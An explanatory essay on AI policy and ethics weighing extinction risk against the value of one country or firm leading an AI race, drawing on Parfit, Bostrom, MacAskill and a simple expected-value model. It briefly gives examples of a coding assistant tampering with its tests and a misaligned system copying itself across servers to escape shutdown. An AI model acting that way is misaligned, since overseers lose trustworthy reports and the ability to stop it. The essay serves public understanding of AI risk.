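# Whether human survival should take priority over who builds advanced AI first

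## What the question is and the terms it needs

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches, and later surpasses, people at most kinds of intellectual work. Many researchers think such systems could kill everyone. In 2023 a number of leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement, drafted at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. American politicians and executives talk about AI as a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI, and President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk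 of an AI Race*, quote all of these and warn that such a race could end with nobody in control of the result.

People who hold the survival-first view think that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI takes priority over who builds advanced AI first. People who hold the winner-first view think that having the right country or company lead is important enough to justify some added extinction risk. In practice, they disagree over whether to race or to pace. Racing means developing AI faster than is advisable on safety grounds alone, in order to be first. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The dispute intensified in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive,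 Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to pace frontier AI development together. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts both statements and disagrees.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. A single system would qualify if it could do most desk jobs as well as a good professional, including tasks as different as drafting a contract, finding the fault in a payroll program and planning a drug trial. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Some of that disagreement is presumably about how much work counts as "most".

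Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs have been too strong for the best human players to beat for years, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, persuasion and military planning. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that can do AI research can help build a successor that is even better at that research.

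Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its builders or users intend. This is harder than giving orders because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They train it by rewarding behavior that looks right, and sometimes the reward does not match what they intended. For example, a coding assistant rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Many different goals also produce the same good behavior during training, so developers may discover which one the system acquired only after its circumstances change. A system with the wrong goal could harm people without malice. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of an anthill in a valley that an engineer, who has nothing against ants, plans to flood for a hydroelectric plant.

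Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, if a system had copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, cutting the power to the developer's own data center would not stop it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count, even if billions of people survived under it. The term's breadth causes confusion, because someone who wants to put "existential risk" first may be worried about an AI that escapes human control or about a permanent dictatorship, and these worries can lead people to support opposite policies. The survival-first view concerns extinction.

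Such a tyranny would become permanent through lock-in, in which a political order or set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can later change it. Dictators so far have grown old and have depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire. A ruler whose army and police were obedient machines would not have to fear mutiny, and might leave the state to an AI system trained to follow the founder's doctrine.

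A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 for an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state might have one if its AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher before any of them fired. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that nuclear powers would take. Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

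The word "race" is misleading unless the winner gains something like a decisive advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives electricity as an example. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not give his descendants control of the world, and every developed country now has electric light. Atomic bombs were different because a country either had them or did not, and no lesser version could destroy half a city. If AI resembles electricity, a two-year delay means a country has somewhat worse AI for two years. The essay criticizes people who dismiss the danger because AI is just another technology, but reject any delay because the winner takes everything. The tradeoff between survival and victory is a serious question only if AI is powerful enough to threaten human survival and give the winner a decisive advantage.

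### Three versions of the survival-first view

The argument for putting survival first is that people under bad leadership may still reform their rulers, outlast them or escape them, while extinction ends those possibilities for everyone, including the winner's citizens. Someone can accept this and still believe that one government would make a far worse leader than another. The claim is about which danger should matter more when a policy lowers one and raises the other. People who say survival "takes priority" hold at least three different positions, which lead to different conclusions in hard cases.

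In the absolute version, no improvement in who builds advanced AI first justifies any added risk of extinction. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a collection of expert answers about human resilience in the age of AI, came close to this view by calling the reduction of extinction risk "an overriding priority", arguing that all other efforts are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That reason is true, but it doesn't establish the absolute version. Everything else a person values depends on being alive, yet people accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. Taken literally, the absolute version would forbid adding a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction even if doing so were certain to prevent a permanent global tyranny.

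The weighted version allows some risk to survival in exchange for a better builder, but gives survival far more weight. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* comes close to this position. It argues that whoever controlled a world transformed by aligned superintelligence would have so much surplus to share that today's quarrels would lose their point. Such a ruler would need only enough decency not to spoil things. The essay says Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg are all decent enough, so swapping one for another matters too little to "trade off against the chance we survive at all". Its position is weighted because it makes an exception for sadists and certain ideologues, so the answer could change with a worse field of candidates. Its optimism about the actual field depends on the idea that rulers build prison camps because they fear revolt, and would stop once nobody could revolt. But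 creed and contempt also motivate persecution, and abundance would not obviously remove them.

The third position, the no-winner version, holds that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, puts it this way: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." The argument is that current techniques do not produce systems that do what their operators intend, and that fixing this would normally take long trial and error, which is unavailable when the first serious error is fatal. The operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, which they neglected, but AI engineers have no such manual. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine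 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where both men work, says that the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

This last version, that nobody wins the race, involves no moral weighing. A fierce patriot could accept it and would then oppose racing for patriotic reasons. Mateusz quotes a critic of racing who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. The no-winner version therefore depends on a technical forecast about whether developers can align superintelligence. If they learned to do so, people who hold this version would have to say how much they care who wins, and would end up either in one of the other positions or outside the view altogether.

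A hypothetical case shows how the three versions differ. Suppose a crash program would raise the chance that a country's side leads from 50 to 80 percent, but would also add one percentage point to the chance of extinction. Holders of the absolute version would refuse at once. Holders of the weighted version would ask how bad the rival's leadership would be and how long it would last, and might accept the program if the answers were bad enough. Holders of the no-winner version would dispute the numbers. They think the winner would die too, so the 30-point gain is worthless, and that finishing the program would raise the chance of extinction by far more than one point.

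### What their opponents hold

The most ambitious reply is that the winner decides how everyone will live. Its proponents would argue that the first government to command superintelligence will be able to overrule every other, and may never have to give up that power. Everyone now alive, and everyone born later, would live under that government's idea of law, speech and worship. Proponents would add that free countries accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than submit to a rival, and would be right to accept some risk again. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears this kind of permanent totalitarian rule. Franzen shares part of this fear, and worries less about AI killing humanity than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". But Franzen holds this view because he doubts the extinction risk, not because he thinks it is worth accepting.

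Another reply is that a government's duty is to its own citizens rather than to the species. They obey its laws and pay its taxes in return for protection, above all from foreign powers, and a government that held back while a rival pressed on would make their safety depend on that rival's restraint. This argument has force, but extinction would kill those citizens too. A government that puts its citizens first must still judge whether the rival or the rush to build advanced AI is the greater danger to them.

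Some people share the survival-first camp's goal but think the best protection is for a careful developer to win the race. Katja Grace, a researcher who disputes this argument, set it out in TIME in 2023: if the safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up deciding everybody's future. Aschenbrenner adds that a developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. Even *Most Technologies Aren't Races* grants that if a group worked out how to align AI but could not persuade everyone else to adopt the solution, it would be better for that group to get there first. People tend to confuse this position with the winner-first view in public debate, but someone who favors racing because it lowers the total risk is not accepting any added risk of extinction for the sake of victory. They disagree with the survival-first camp about what makes survival more likely.

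### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies lead by a margin of months. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms, including the food-delivery company Meituan, make competitive models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might be gone. By November 27, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might be up to nine months behind.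 The frontier is also advancing quickly. It has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch AI index since September 2024, and about eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from its successor GPT-5.5.

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different things. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October. A small difference in scores can still take months to close. The gap also varies by subject. In a test by British and American government testers, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

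Anyone deciding between racing and pacing needs to know how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would become if American companies slowed down, and even a perfect measurement of today's gap would not show that. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) raise this question in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. Chinese developers draw on their own chips, talent and data, but also on American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The more they depend on American sources, the more an American slowdown would slow them too, and the less of its lead the United States would give up by pacing.

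### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

The survival-first view, in both its absolute and weighted versions, rests on a moral premise and several factual ones. The moral premise is that human extinction is so much worse than living under the wrong power that avoiding extinction should govern policy. The factual premises are that AI could cause extinction, that racing makes this more likely, and that a country which held back would not just hand the lead to someone more careless. The case for racing also combines several claims. Mateusz separates four that its advocates usually treat as one: that some achievable AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying remains its best option even after rivals react. Only the second of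 these is a claim about values.

Moral premises have to be tested by argument, which means applying a principle to hard cases and seeing who can accept the results. A survey cannot prove them. If nine in ten people said they would rather risk extinction than live under a foreign power, politicians would learn what voters will accept, but not whether those voters were right. Factual premises can be tested against evidence, some much better than others. Budgets, speeches and export rules are evidence about whether Beijing is racing toward superintelligence at all, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. The history of nuclear weapons offers precedents for rivals reaching or failing to reach a bargain. A mathematical model can show when competition would push developers to skimp on safety, though only their conduct shows whether they do. The chance of extinction is the hardest to estimate, because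 there are no past cases to count. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Because the premises are separate, two people can hold the same values and still want opposite policies. Someone who fully accepts the weighted version, but expects China to race recklessly whatever the United States does, may support an American race in order to keep humanity alive.

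## Moral theory: extinction compared with rule by the wrong power

### The loss of the future

The survival-first view needs a reason why killing everyone is so much worse than killing almost everyone. Without one, extinction is only the largest of many possible disasters, and a sufficiently bad government might be comparably bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the reason that most later writers rely on. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Counting only deaths, they are right, because at today's population the first war would kill more than eight billion people and killing the survivors would add about 80 million.

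Parfit believed that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilization lasted a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. If 1 percent survived, they could rebuild, and everything their descendants did would depend on that survival.

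People can accept this for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, point to the enormous number of happy lives that extinction would prevent. Others think the sum matters little and care about what Parfit, borrowing from Henry Sidgwick, calls "ideal goods": science, art, and progress toward a just worldwide community. The greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. The choice between these reasons matters more for AI than it did for nuclear war. A permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects fed, healthy and fairly cheerful would preserve much of what utilitarians value. But it could also end moral progress and most free inquiry, which people who care about ideal goods might find nearly as bad as extinction.

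The German philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1958 that people could stake "individual life as well as all life" for the sake of a life worth living. Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued that same year over the choice between survival and freedom. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) replied that Jaspers had taken a rule for individuals and applied it to the species. Socrates accepted death rather than betray his conscience, but he gave up only his own life. A government that stakes everyone's life on its beliefs sacrifices other people, including future generations who have no say. Schell called this "a principle of aggression by a few against all".

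Schell also thought it absurd to sacrifice humanity to save liberty, because liberty exists only in people's lives. It would be like burning down a house to redecorate the living room. This comparison is a strong argument against choosing certain extinction, but a weaker one against accepting a small added risk, since homeowners do accept a slight risk of fire to get a better kitchen. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because even a small risk needs justifying to the people who bear it.

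In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates the scale of the future that Parfit described. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10 trillion stars by his estimate. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still argues that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human decisions can change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that, for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

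In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom repeated the calculation for a much smaller future, in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, or about 10 quadrillion lives in total. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would still save 100 million of those lives in expectation. Bostrom summed up the policy as "maxipok", which means maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. On this view, slowing AI development does almost no harm in itself. That is a reason for people impatient for AI's benefits to accept delay, but not yet for people who fear losing to a rival, because the calculation leaves out what the rival might do in the meantime.

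The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the size of these numbers. In his model every century carries some risk of extinction, so later centuries count for less because humanity may not reach them. Eliminating this century's risk would then be worth at most as much as the century itself, according to a summary of his 2023 paper, *High risk, low reward*. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. Removing the risk from this one raises the figure to five, a large gain but not an astronomical one. But if this century is unusually dangerous and aligned superintelligence would make later ones safe, as many people who fear AI believe, surviving it would again be worth nearly the whole future. Thorstad's model does not favor the winner-first view either, since a future that is probably short also limits how long a tyranny could last.

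### People who will exist anyway

These arguments give weight to people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Schell noted that extinction seems the greatest possible misfortune, yet "it doesn't seem to happen to anybody", since neither the dead nor the unborn can feel the loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the harm of extinction is whatever living people would lose. In 2003, Bostrom estimated this loss for six billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, and judged it to be in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would still be very important, but it would no longer outweigh every other concern. About 60 million people die every year, so anyone who thinks advanced AI could soon cure aging also has a person-affecting reason to want it quickly, even at some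 risk.

This seems to help the winner-first side, but it also weakens their case, because their gravest warning is about generations living under a tyrant, and person-affecting views discount most of those people too. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, which compares nuclear war with Soviet domination, McMahan (1986) uses a point of Parfit's to explain why. If the Soviet Union had come to dominate the world, different couples would have met, and even the same couples would have conceived at different times. Eventually nobody alive would have existed without Soviet rule. As long as their lives were worth living, they could not say that Soviet rule had made them worse off. Person-affecting views therefore remove most of the long-term weight from both dangers, leaving mainly a comparison of what each would do to people alive now.

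McMahan thought that comparison favored survival. Most people under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and most Westerners probably would have too. Anyone who preferred death could still have chosen it, whereas nuclear war would have killed people who wanted to live. But a government with complete surveillance might prevent suicide. Parfit imagines a hell in which sadistic tyrants do this and make most lives worse than nothing. Unless the new rulers would be that cruel, people alive today have far more to lose from extinction than from a change of rulers.

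McMahan also argued that future people should count. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, and the natural explanation is that doing so would harm the child. But if a miserable life is a harm, a good life should be a benefit, and if there is a moral reason to benefit people, there is a moral reason to bring happy people into existence. One reply is that a child who never exists has no complaint. McMahan answered with the example of a policy that gives the living small benefits but lowers the quality of life in the distant future. Because the policy also changes who is born, nobody in that future can complain of it, but it still seems plainly wrong.

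Many philosophers still resist the conclusion because it appears to give everyone a moral reason to have children. McMahan conceded that the conclusion does not fully explain why extinction is so bad. Failing to settle a second planet could deny life to as many people as extinction on this one, yet hardly anyone thinks it would be as bad. Extinction would also end human culture while it is still developing, and the prospect of being the last generation would make many living people's projects pointless. Both losses give someone who rejects utilitarian arithmetic a reason to treat extinction as special.

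### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

McMahan preferred Soviet rule to nuclear war partly because such rule "could not be expected to last forever". Schell made the same point, writing that every political system is "subject to change and decline, whereas extinction is eternal". The argument that survival should come first because people can recover from bad rule therefore depends on recovery remaining possible.

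In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined existential risk to include disasters that people survive but never recover from. The definition left out a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade, but included a stable and intolerant world government. Bostrom suggested that a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, and that the world might then reflect only that group's peculiar values.

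The argument for putting existential risk first therefore does not, by itself, justify putting survival ahead of who wins. Suppose that pacing would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raise the chance of a permanent global tyranny by three. Someone who followed maxipok and counted both as existential catastrophes would have to favor racing. Maxipok supports the survival-first view only if extinction is worse than tyranny, or if policy can do more to prevent it.

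In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan examined how a tyranny might become permanent. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, but totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China weakened after Stalin and Mao died and their successors lost the will to continue it. Subjects and officials could also compare their lives with those in rich, free countries nearby. Caplan feared that technology could remove the problem of succession, for example by extending a ruler's life, and that a world government would leave no free countries for comparison. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a global totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained.

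Those figures are one economist's guesses, made before today's AI systems existed, so their pattern is more useful than their exact values. In Caplan's account, the danger comes from having no countries outside the regime's control, whoever is in charge. A democracy that gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it to absorb its rivals would therefore also make permanent tyranny more likely. Fear of lock-in is a reason to stop a bad power from winning, but it is also a reason to stop anyone from winning completely, and the second reason does not support a race for domination.

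In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how a regime could use AGI to preserve its goals. Constitutions and scriptures drift in meaning because each generation reinterprets them. A regime with AGI could store digital minds that understood the founders' intentions in detail, keep identical copies in many places, and consult them to settle disputes. Error correction would prevent the copies from changing, and AI systems with the same goals would do the work of officials and soldiers. If the regime also held most of the world's economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it. The three concluded that such an institution could probably pursue its original goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

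This conclusion shows only that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone would build one or that the first country to develop AGI could become dominant enough to do so. It also assumes that the founders have solved alignment, since otherwise they would lock in their machines' goals instead of their own. Still, it weakens the argument that humanity could recover from a bad regime. Every regime that has fallen so far was run by people, so those collapses are weaker evidence about a regime run by machines.

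### Futures worse than extinction

Some permanent futures could be worse than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi for the research group Forethought, describes one in which someone uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a vast number of beings in excruciating pain throughout very long lives. Hardly anyone would prefer that to a painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi add that such a hell seems to become about ten times as bad with ten times as many victims, but a paradise does not seem to become ten times as good when it is ten times as large.

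If both impressions are correct, suffering could go on adding up across the about 10²² star systems within reach long after the value of happiness had leveled off. Even a minuscule chance of that outcome would make human survival worse than extinction in expectation, and the best policy might be to hasten extinction. MacAskill and Assadi use this uncomfortable conclusion to argue against setting a limit on how good things can be but none on how bad they can be. Someone who kept both assumptions would have to abandon the survival-first view, but would have no reason to adopt the winner-first view.

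The dispute over AI requires distinguishing harsh rule from a future worse than extinction. Most governments that people fear want obedience, and some want their subjects to prosper. People under them can be frightened and unfree and still have lives worth living. Rule would be worse than extinction if the ruler valued suffering for its own sake, or was indifferent to it and had some use for beings that suffered. A misaligned AI, or a war between AI systems that threatened each other with cruelty, could also produce a future worse than extinction. The risk of such a future therefore does not clearly favor racing to build advanced AI first. It would favor racing if one likely winner were much more prone to cruelty than the others and racing did not make a misaligned AI more likely.

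### Improving a future that survives

Another objection to the survival-first view is that humanity might survive, avoid tyranny, hell, and every other recognized catastrophe, and still end up with only a small part of what it could have had. MacAskill developed this idea in *Better Futures*, an essay series Forethought published in 2025. Its basic model multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives, measured as a share of the best future it could realistically reach.

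Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and a surviving future would achieve 10 percent of the best possible value. The expected value is 0.8 times 0.1, or 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk of extinction, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, perfecting the surviving future would add 36 times as much expected value as eliminating the risk of extinction.

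The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that survivors would achieve only 10 percent of what is possible. If they could expect to achieve 90 percent, securing survival would be worth more than perfecting the future. The ratio also compares eliminating all risk of extinction with making the future perfect, and no government can do either. A better comparison is between improvements of one percentage point. With the original figures, raising the quality of the future by one point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. But it may be more than eight times as hard, since people agree more about avoiding extinction than about what would make the distant future better.

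MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following maxipok leads to the wrong policy. In it, terrorists have weapons that create a 1 percent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but its authoritarian and uniform culture would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. The expected value is 99 percent of the original future's value without the government and 95 percent with it. Maxipok still implies choosing the government, because a 5 percent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

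Behind the example is a way of dividing up the effects of any policy. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript *b* for doing nothing and *x* for the policy. The change in expected value is

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The first term is what the policy gains by making catastrophe less likely, and the second is what it gains by improving the future that follows. For the world government, the first is +1 percent and the second is −5 percent, for a total of −4 percent. A survival-first argument based only on the first term is incomplete, as is a winner-first argument based only on the second.

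Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures fell into two groups, one almost worthless and the other almost perfect, because then only the odds of the good group would matter. Some people expect this because they think any decent civilization will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. The optimistic claim in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that a ruler with unlimited wealth would need only a little decency can be defended in a similar way. People's wants for themselves tend to run out, while a wish to do good can absorb any amount of money. A ruler who owned the galaxy and had even a faint wish to do good would therefore end up spending almost everything on it.

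MacAskill and Assadi are unconvinced. Some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. A ruler might also have sincere but mistaken moral aims, such as filling space with temples to a god. A dictator who suspected that a good argument might change those aims could arrange never to hear it. If groups with different values divided the universe among themselves, the result could fall anywhere between worthless and excellent. A small change in their shares would slightly change its value, so who held power at the start would matter even if nobody was a tyrant.

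A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that cases where a rule of thumb fails do not refute it. Bostrom had called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and the reader argued that it should be judged by whether people who use it do better than people who use something else. This is a fair defense of maxipok as everyday advice, but it does not help much with AI, because the choice between racing and pacing is the sort of unusual case in which survival and the quality of the future might conflict.

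Even so, caring about the quality of the future doesn't necessarily support the winner-first view. MacAskill and Assadi recommend spreading power so that no country or company predominates, encouraging moral reflection before irreversible decisions, and possibly slowing AGI through international agreements to give people more time to think. They therefore treat slowing down as a way to make the future better as well as safer. Quality alone is also a poor guide. Parfit imagines a disease that leaves only the French, the best-off people on Earth, able to have children. Average quality of life over the following centuries rises because everyone else has disappeared. Parfit called it absurd to conclude that this would be better, and it would be a similar mistake to judge an AI race only by how well its survivors would live.

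### Special duties to compatriots

The arguments so far count people equally wherever they live, but governments favor their own citizens, and some philosophers think they have good reason to. Thomas Hurka, in *The Justification of National Partiality* (1997), bases special duties on shared history, though a history of doing wrong together creates none. A husband and wife owe each other particular care partly because of what they have done together. Compatriots have also done good together, by creating institutions that benefit one another. Their tie is looser than a marriage, since each citizen contributes little and most never meet, but the benefits are large.

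If Hurka is right, an American president may care more about preserving Americans' freedoms than foreigners', and may go to greater lengths to keep a rival from ruling Americans. A Chinese leader may reason the same way. Because national partiality gives each government a reason to want its own victory, a neutral observer cannot use it to decide who should win. If both governments act on it, both may race.

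Helping compatriots more than foreigners is also easier to justify than endangering foreigners for compatriots' sake. A father may buy shoes for his own daughter rather than for a stranger's child, but he may not speed past a playground to get her to school on time. Schell objected to nuclear deterrence on similar grounds, arguing that one or two countries were claiming a right to jeopardize all the others in the name of their own beliefs. Patriots' willingness to die for their country does not answer this objection because, as McMahan points out, each person's willingness to risk their own life does not mean that everyone is willing to risk everyone's life.

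Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If a crash program added one percentage point to the chance of extinction, it would cause more than 80 million expected deaths, all but three or four million of them in other countries. The U.S. government would have to value each American life as much as about 23 foreign lives for the risk to Americans to weigh as much as the risk to everyone else. Few defenders of partiality would give compatriots that much extra weight where killing is concerned.

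A defender of racing can reasonably reply that foreigners also have a stake in who leads, and that some of them would rather bear a small risk of extinction than live under the rival. If the rival is going to race anyway, restraint doesn't spare them the danger and may only change who imposes it. Allied governments could agree to share the risk on their citizens' behalf, which would meet part of the objection about consent. But most countries have not joined either side's effort, and they would bear the risk of extinction too. Partiality supports the winner-first view most strongly when losing would devastate one country in particular and racing adds almost no risk for anyone else.

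### Making the builder matter less

If people fight over who builds advanced AI because the builder's values will prevail, one remedy is to agree beforehand that the builder's values won't decide what the AI does. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It should then act where those wishes agree, rather than follow its programmers' orders or moral opinions.

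"Extrapolated" means that the system considers what people would ask for if they understood more, rather than only what they ask for now. For example, a woman who wants a diamond might point to box A because she doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. If she knew, she would want box B. "Coherent" means that the system acts on wishes that most people's extrapolations share, and holds back where they conflict. One of Yudkowsky's aims for the proposal was to give people no motive to fight over who writes the program. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* illustrates this with a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Each believes that wiser and better-informed people would share his outlook, so each could accept the same procedure and expect the result to support his views.

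The same book proposes a simpler rule, the common good principle, under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom suggested that companies could begin by promising to give humanity as a whole any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, while shareholders kept the rest. The promise would cost a company little today because such profits are so unlikely, and it would be easier to make now than after someone had started to earn them.

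Both proposals would make winning less valuable if rivals believed them. A country that expected to receive its share and keep its way of life under either winner would have much less reason to cut corners on safety. Neither proposal makes superintelligence easier to align. Coherent extrapolated volition makes it harder, because a developer must be able to get a system to follow a plain instruction before getting it to follow an idealized version of everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky later said coherent extrapolated volition was too complicated to be the goal of the first superintelligence.

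Someone must also choose the procedure, and that choice is not neutral. The programmers would have to decide whether to include children, people with severe dementia, the dead, animals and digital minds. They would also have to decide how much knowledge to add, in what order, and when a person has changed so much that the resulting wishes belong to someone else. They would need a rule for how much agreement counts as coherence, and different rules could produce different outcomes. A believer who thinks that faith matters more than reflection might reject the whole procedure as one side's philosophy presented as neutral. The common good principle is similarly open to interpretation, because Washington and Beijing could each read "widely shared ethical ideals" in their own favor. Whoever controlled the machine could also announce either policy and then run a different program, so a rival would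 still want to inspect the code or build the machine first.

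## Decision theory: how much extinction risk a better winner could justify

A government that doubts its rival's promises still has to decide how much extinction risk to accept for a better chance of leading. Under the absolute version of the survival-first view, it should accept none. Anyone who rejects that version needs a way to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of a rival winning. The standard method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

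### A simple model

Let a future led by the preferred builder be worth 1, a future led by the rival *r*, and extinction 0. If *r* is 0.9, the rival-led future is worth a tenth less than the preferred one. If *r* is 0, it is as bad as extinction, and if *r* is negative, it is worse. *r* is an average over possible outcomes, so it already includes the chance of recovery. For example, if people under the rival had an 80 percent chance of eventually regaining a future worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of a permanent tyranny worth 0.1, *r* would be 0.82.

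Each policy has a probability *p* of extinction and a probability *q* that the preferred builder leads if humanity survives. Its expected value is

(1 − *p*)(*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

The first bracket is the chance of survival, and the rest is the average value of a future in which people survive.

Suppose that coordinating with the rival gives each side an even chance of leading (*q* = 0.5) and carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, while racing raises *q* to 0.8. If *r* is 0.5, a surviving future under coordination is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and multiplying by the 95 percent chance of survival gives 0.7125. Under racing, a surviving future is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Racing breaks even with coordination when (1 − *p*) × 0.9 equals 0.7125, which makes *p* about 21 percent. Other values of *r* give very different answers.

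| Value of a rival-led future (*r*) | Surviving future if coordinating | Surviving future if racing | Extinction risk at which racing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 21% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 41% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 66% |

The acceptable risk rises from 8 percent in the top row to 66 percent in the bottom row, although the technology is the same. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact and still want opposite policies. Two people who both put *r* at 0.5 could also want opposite policies if one thought racing carried a 10 percent risk of extinction and the other thought 30 percent. Much of the dispute is about how much racing raises *p* and about *r*, which depends on what the rival government is like.

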